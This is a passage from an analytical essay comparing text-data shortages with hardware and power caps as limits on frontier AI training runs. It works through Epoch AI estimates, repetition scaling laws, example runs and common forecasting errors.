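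- 2 quadrillion tokens of text, plus 4 quadrillion from images and video, make 6 quadrillion.
- The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
- Filtering for quality removes 80 per cent, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
- Ten epochs turn this into 24 quadrillion, which Epoch AI rounds to 20.

Without the ten epochs, the onset point is 0.3 × (2.4 × 10^15)², or about 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the published upper end of 2 × 10^32. Almost all of the difference comes from counting ten passes over the text as ten times as much text, a factor that becomes 100 when squared.

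The upper end of the published range already includes repetition, so adding a further allowance for it counts it twice. The range also includes repeated tokens at full value. Under the saturating law of Muennighoff and colleagues, a run at 100 times the onset point is worth only 43 times the onset point in effective compute.

Removing the epochs would also change the ranking. Epoch AI doesn't give an average number of epochs, but if it was three, removing them would divide the whole data range by nine. On the same rough assumptions as before, a text shortage would then begin before the power limit was reached more than 40% of the time.

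### A procedure for one developer

A better comparison starts from one developer's run and measures how much each limit takes away from it.

1. Fix the developer, the year and the kind of run, including whether the model is dense and how much of the computing will go into training on text.
2. Set the hardware cap, the largest run that the developer's chips, power and money allow in that year.
3. Count the unique tokens that the developer can use and calculate the onset point for a single pass.
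4. If the cap is above the onset point, calculate the effective compute at the cap.
5. Report two shortfalls: from the run that the developer wanted to the cap, and from the cap to the effective compute.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible values for the text, the cap and the law of repetition.

An estimate of the hardware limit has to include the share of the total supply that one training run can use, because a chip can work on only one run at a time. An estimate of the public text available to a run doesn't, because any number of developers can train on the same web page. Estimates of private and licensed text do have to account for access, since a publisher may sell to only some developers.

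OpenAI provides an example of the second step. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the company used 0.2 GW of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it had given half of the 1.9 GW to a single 90-day run, that run would have drawn 35 times the power of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run for 1.25 times as long. If 8-bit arithmetic and newer chips also tripled the computing per watt, the cap would be about 130 times Llama's 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

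The figure of one half is a guess, but better figures are becoming available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The length of the run is also uncertain. In 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that frontier training had settled at around two months, but in a separate study of training times it projected that runs would approach nine months around 2027. Going from two months to nine changes the cap by a factor of 4.5.

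Which limit comes first also depends on the year. With 450 trillion unique tokens, the onset point for a dense model is 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 11 times OpenAI's cap at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's power kept tripling each year and its computing per watt kept improving by 40 per cent a year, the cap would pass the onset point in the second half of 2027. If the cap grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the growth in computing power of newly sold chips reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it would pass the onset point about a year later.

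### Two cases

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 2 × 10^30 FLOP and has 450 trillion unique tokens, with an onset point of 6 × 10^28 FLOP. The token count equals the lower end of Epoch AI's data range, but here we assume it excludes repetition. In the first case, the hardware cap is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030. In the second, it is 2 × 10^30 FLOP, the top of the range for power across several sites.

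The lenient law is the saturating law of Muennighoff and colleagues. The strict law treats surplus parameters the same way but uses Qin and colleagues' formula for the most that repetition can add. For a corpus this large, that maximum is only about 5 per cent of the corpus.

| | Cap of 2 × 10^29 | Cap of 2 × 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 3.3 | 33 |
| Epochs at constant tokens per parameter | 1.8 | 5.8 |
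| Effective compute, lenient law | 1.9 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Discount factor, lenient law | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Effective compute, strict law | 1.6 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Discount factor, strict law | 0.79 | 0.15 |

(The lenient law's own best split uses slightly more epochs, about two and about seven. The strict law puts almost all the extra computing into a larger model.)

In the first case, the hardware limit cuts the developer's intended run by 90 per cent. The shortage of text then cuts what remains by 4 per cent under the lenient law, or 21 per cent under the strict one. Hardware is the larger limit under either law, even though the run is well past the onset point.

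In the second case, the hardware limit causes no loss, but the shortage of text reduces the developer's effective compute by 35 per cent under the lenient law and 85 per cent under the strict one. Under the strict law, ten times the hardware gives less than twice the effective compute, so a developer who believed that law would have little reason to build the larger cluster for pretraining.

Other strict laws give different numbers. With the penalty that Lovelace and colleagues add, and ordinary weight decay, the developer would do best to make one pass over the data and enlarge the model. If surplus parameters keep their full value, as in that law, the discount factors are 0.88 and 0.36. The overshoot of 33 is also just below the point, around 40, where extra computing stops helping in Chai and Xiong's fits for small models. If that held for a corpus of this size, a run at the second cap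 would be close to the largest worth making with an untuned recipe.

These differences in effective compute come from very small differences in loss. In the second case, with the constants of Muennighoff and colleagues, the lenient and strict laws give losses about 0.003 apart, roughly half the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong treat as real in their experiments.

### Repeating the calculation with other values

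The first case looks like a mild shortage, but plausible changes to a single input can make the shortage disappear or become severe.

| Change to the first case | Onset point (FLOP) | Overshoot | Discount factor, lenient | Discount factor, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^28 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Half as much text | 1.5 × 10^28 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Twice as much text | 2.4 × 10^29 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
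| Run a quarter as long | 6 × 10^28 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Very sparse model | 5 × 10^27 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The last row is based on Vladimir Nesov's 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, which draws on measurements of sparse, mixture-of-experts models. A model that uses one in eight of its parameters does best with about three times as many training tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses one in 32 does best with about six times as many. Nesov multiplies 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta found best for its largest Llama 3 model, by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparser model.

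For a ratio of τ tokens per active parameter, the onset point is 6U²/τ, so raising τ from 20 to 240 lowers it twelvefold. The figure of 240 comes from multiplying two separate findings, and nobody has shown that they combine this way at frontier scale. The repetition laws were also fitted to dense models. But many frontier models are sparse, so a comparison that uses 20 tokens per parameter may place the text shortage about 1.7 years too late if computing grows 4.5-fold a year, or 2.7 years too late if it grows 2.5-fold.

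On these numbers, the hypothetical OpenAI run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would reach the onset point if the model were very sparse, but would use only about a tenth of the computing needed to reach it if the model were dense.

### What counts as binding

Which limit comes first can depend on the threshold for saying that text "binds". The table gives the amount of computing at which a developer with 450 trillion unique tokens would reach each threshold.

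| Threshold | Lenient law (FLOP) | Strict law (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A single pass no longer suffices | 6 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^28 |
| The shortage costs 10 per cent of the computing | 4 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| The next FLOP is worth half of one spent on new text | 1.6 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 |
| The shortage costs half of the computing | 4 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^29 |

With a cap of 2 × 10^29, text runs short first only by the first threshold under the lenient law. Under the strict law, text runs short first by the first two thresholds and ties with the cap by the third. With a cap of 2 × 10^30, text runs short first by every threshold except the last under the lenient law, and by every threshold under the strict law.

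The right threshold depends on its purpose. Someone deciding when to start buying licensed text should use the first or second, because contracts and legal checks take time. A developer deciding whether to build a larger cluster needs the third, because that decision is about the next unit of computing. A forecaster who wants to know when progress will visibly slow might use the last.

### How a shortage of text raises the need for chips

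A shortage of text also increases the need for chips and power, because repeating text and enlarging the model to make up for it both use more computing. Suppose a developer with the same corpus wants a model as good as 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP would produce with unlimited new text. Under the lenient law, it needs 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, or 50% more. To match 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP on new text, it needs 6 × 10^30, or 2.3 times as much.

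Under the strict law, matching the performance of even a 3 × 10^29 FLOP run that has enough text takes about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and no amount of computing does much better. If the hardware cap is 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, the developer in the lenient example will queue for more chips, and outsiders will probably blame the chip supply, even though the cap would have been sufficient with enough text.

Synthetic data has a similar effect. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how much computing it would take for one model to write training text for another trained with ten times as much computing. The smaller model would write out each answer step by step, using about ten times the computing per answer, which Epoch AI estimated would raise the quality to that of a model trained with ten times as much. Generating the text would then take about as much computing as training on it, doubling the total. Epoch AI called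 this speculative.

Reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, also replaces human text with computing. According to Epoch AI, training DeepSeek's R1 model involved generating trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. Epoch AI considers compute the tighter limit for general-purpose models because public text and other media can support at least a few more years of growth, and because reasoning training in effect uses computing to generate data.

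Developers can allow for this in the fifth step by also calculating how much computing they would need to reach their target quality with the text they have. If that amount exceeds the cap but the amount needed with new text does not, the two limits are acting together, and either more text or more hardware would help.

A hardware limit can also hide a text shortage completely, if it keeps training runs below the point where the shortage would begin to affect them. The shortage then appears once new chips arrive, although the text has not changed.

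### Three judgements about the order

In 2024, Epoch AI argued that power would become a limit first because the American grid faced slow connections, a shortage of transmission lines, and a conflict between new gas plants and commitments to cut carbon emissions. But it also thought that power supply would be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has expanded quickly before. It has since become less certain whether power or chips will be the first limit, because memory has been the main constraint on chip supply and developers have found ways to generate their own power.

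Lovelace and colleagues think data is already the limit, writing that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck". They argue this because developers now filter web text heavily, repeat selected parts of it, and add a late stage of training on specialised collections. Collections of mathematics, code and text in less common languages are often orders of magnitude smaller than the computing budget could use.

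This is good evidence of a shortage of high-quality and specialised text, but weaker evidence of a shortage overall, because filtering can improve a model even when the developer has plenty of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4) needs about 41 trillion tokens, well below the 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for public human text.

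However, a very sparse model with the same budget would do best with about 140 trillion tokens. The Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout corpora, which Nesov cites, contain 36 and 40 trillion. If the figure of 240 tokens per active parameter is right, the total volume of text may already be short too, at least for text that developers consider good enough to use.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which concerns models that learn to fill in hidden words, makes a broader version of the argument. It says that web text grows roughly linearly while computing grows exponentially, and that developers can always add chips or train for longer, so computing is effectively unlimited in the long run. If both trends continue, text will eventually run short, but which limit comes first also depends on how close each one is now. Chip supply and training time are also limited, so treating computing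 as unlimited rules out in advance the possibility that it runs short first.

Nesov expects both to slow at about the same time. The cost of the largest training systems was growing 2.35-fold a year, which would take it to about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once spending stops growing, computing can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth that Nesov projects from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

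A 2028 system could train a model with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. At 240 tokens per active parameter, that run would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov suggests that a developer might repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but he doubts that this would work well and expects much of the computing to go to video or other uses. In 2025, when developers had published only the first results of reasoning training, he also doubted that it would create new abilities rather than draw out those a model had already gained in pretraining.

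Epoch AI's growth rates give some support to the timing. If the largest training run grows 4.5 times a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, it would reach 6 × 10^28 FLOP, where the data shortage would begin, in late 2028. The largest run would take a quarter of the world's AI chips only a few months later. Both dates are uncertain and close together, so neither limit clearly comes first.

Readers who commented on Nesov's post disagreed about the size of the slowdown. One calculated that computing would keep growing by about 1.56 times a year, from 1.3 times as many chips and 1.2 times the performance, and argued that chip designers' profit margins would shrink if spending stopped rising. Nesov replied that removing those margins could cut the cost of a training system by about 60 per cent at most, which would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader suggested that large corpora already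 describe the same facts in many different ways, so repeating them would help less than repeating small ones. Qin and colleagues later fitted a law in which repetition also helps less as the corpus grows.

If Nesov is right about hardware, the text shortage would also worsen more slowly. With text growing 7 per cent a year, the onset point rises about 14 per cent a year, because it depends on the square of the amount of text. If computing grew 1.4 times a year, the overshoot would rise by only about 22 per cent a year, whereas it would triple each year at the rate of growth before the slowdown. Developers would therefore have longer to find other sources of data before the shortage became more severe.

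### Common errors

Most mistaken comparisons leave a visible sign. The last column gives the size of the error in the examples above.

| Error | How it shows | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Counting repetition twice | The stock of "available tokens" is larger than any count of unique text | 100-fold in FLOP for ten epochs |
| Comparing the start of a text shortage with the end of hardware growth | There is a date for each limit but no estimate of the loss | Up to 70-fold on the lenient law |
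| Using 20 tokens per parameter for a sparse model | The text needed does not change with the share of active parameters | About 12-fold |
| Giving one run an unrealistic share of the chips | The calculation gives no share, or one far above current practice | About 10-fold |
| Assuming a convenient length of run | The cap is in FLOP, with no number of days | About 4.5-fold |
| Dividing public text among developers | The text limit falls as the number of developers rises | 25-fold for five developers |
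| Comparing growth rates alone | The conclusion has no year or starting level | Cannot be estimated |
| Counting all computing as training on new text | There is no allowance for reasoning training, synthetic data or experiments | Depends on the run |

Several of these errors can partly cancel. A forecaster who counts repetition twice and uses the dense ratio for a sparse model overstates the text limit both times, but may still get a plausible ranking by also giving a single run too many chips. Comparing the final answer with another forecast is therefore not enough, and the inputs need to be checked one at a time. The number of unique tokens and the number of tokens per active parameter come first, because the onset point depends on the square of the first and is inversely proportional to the second.
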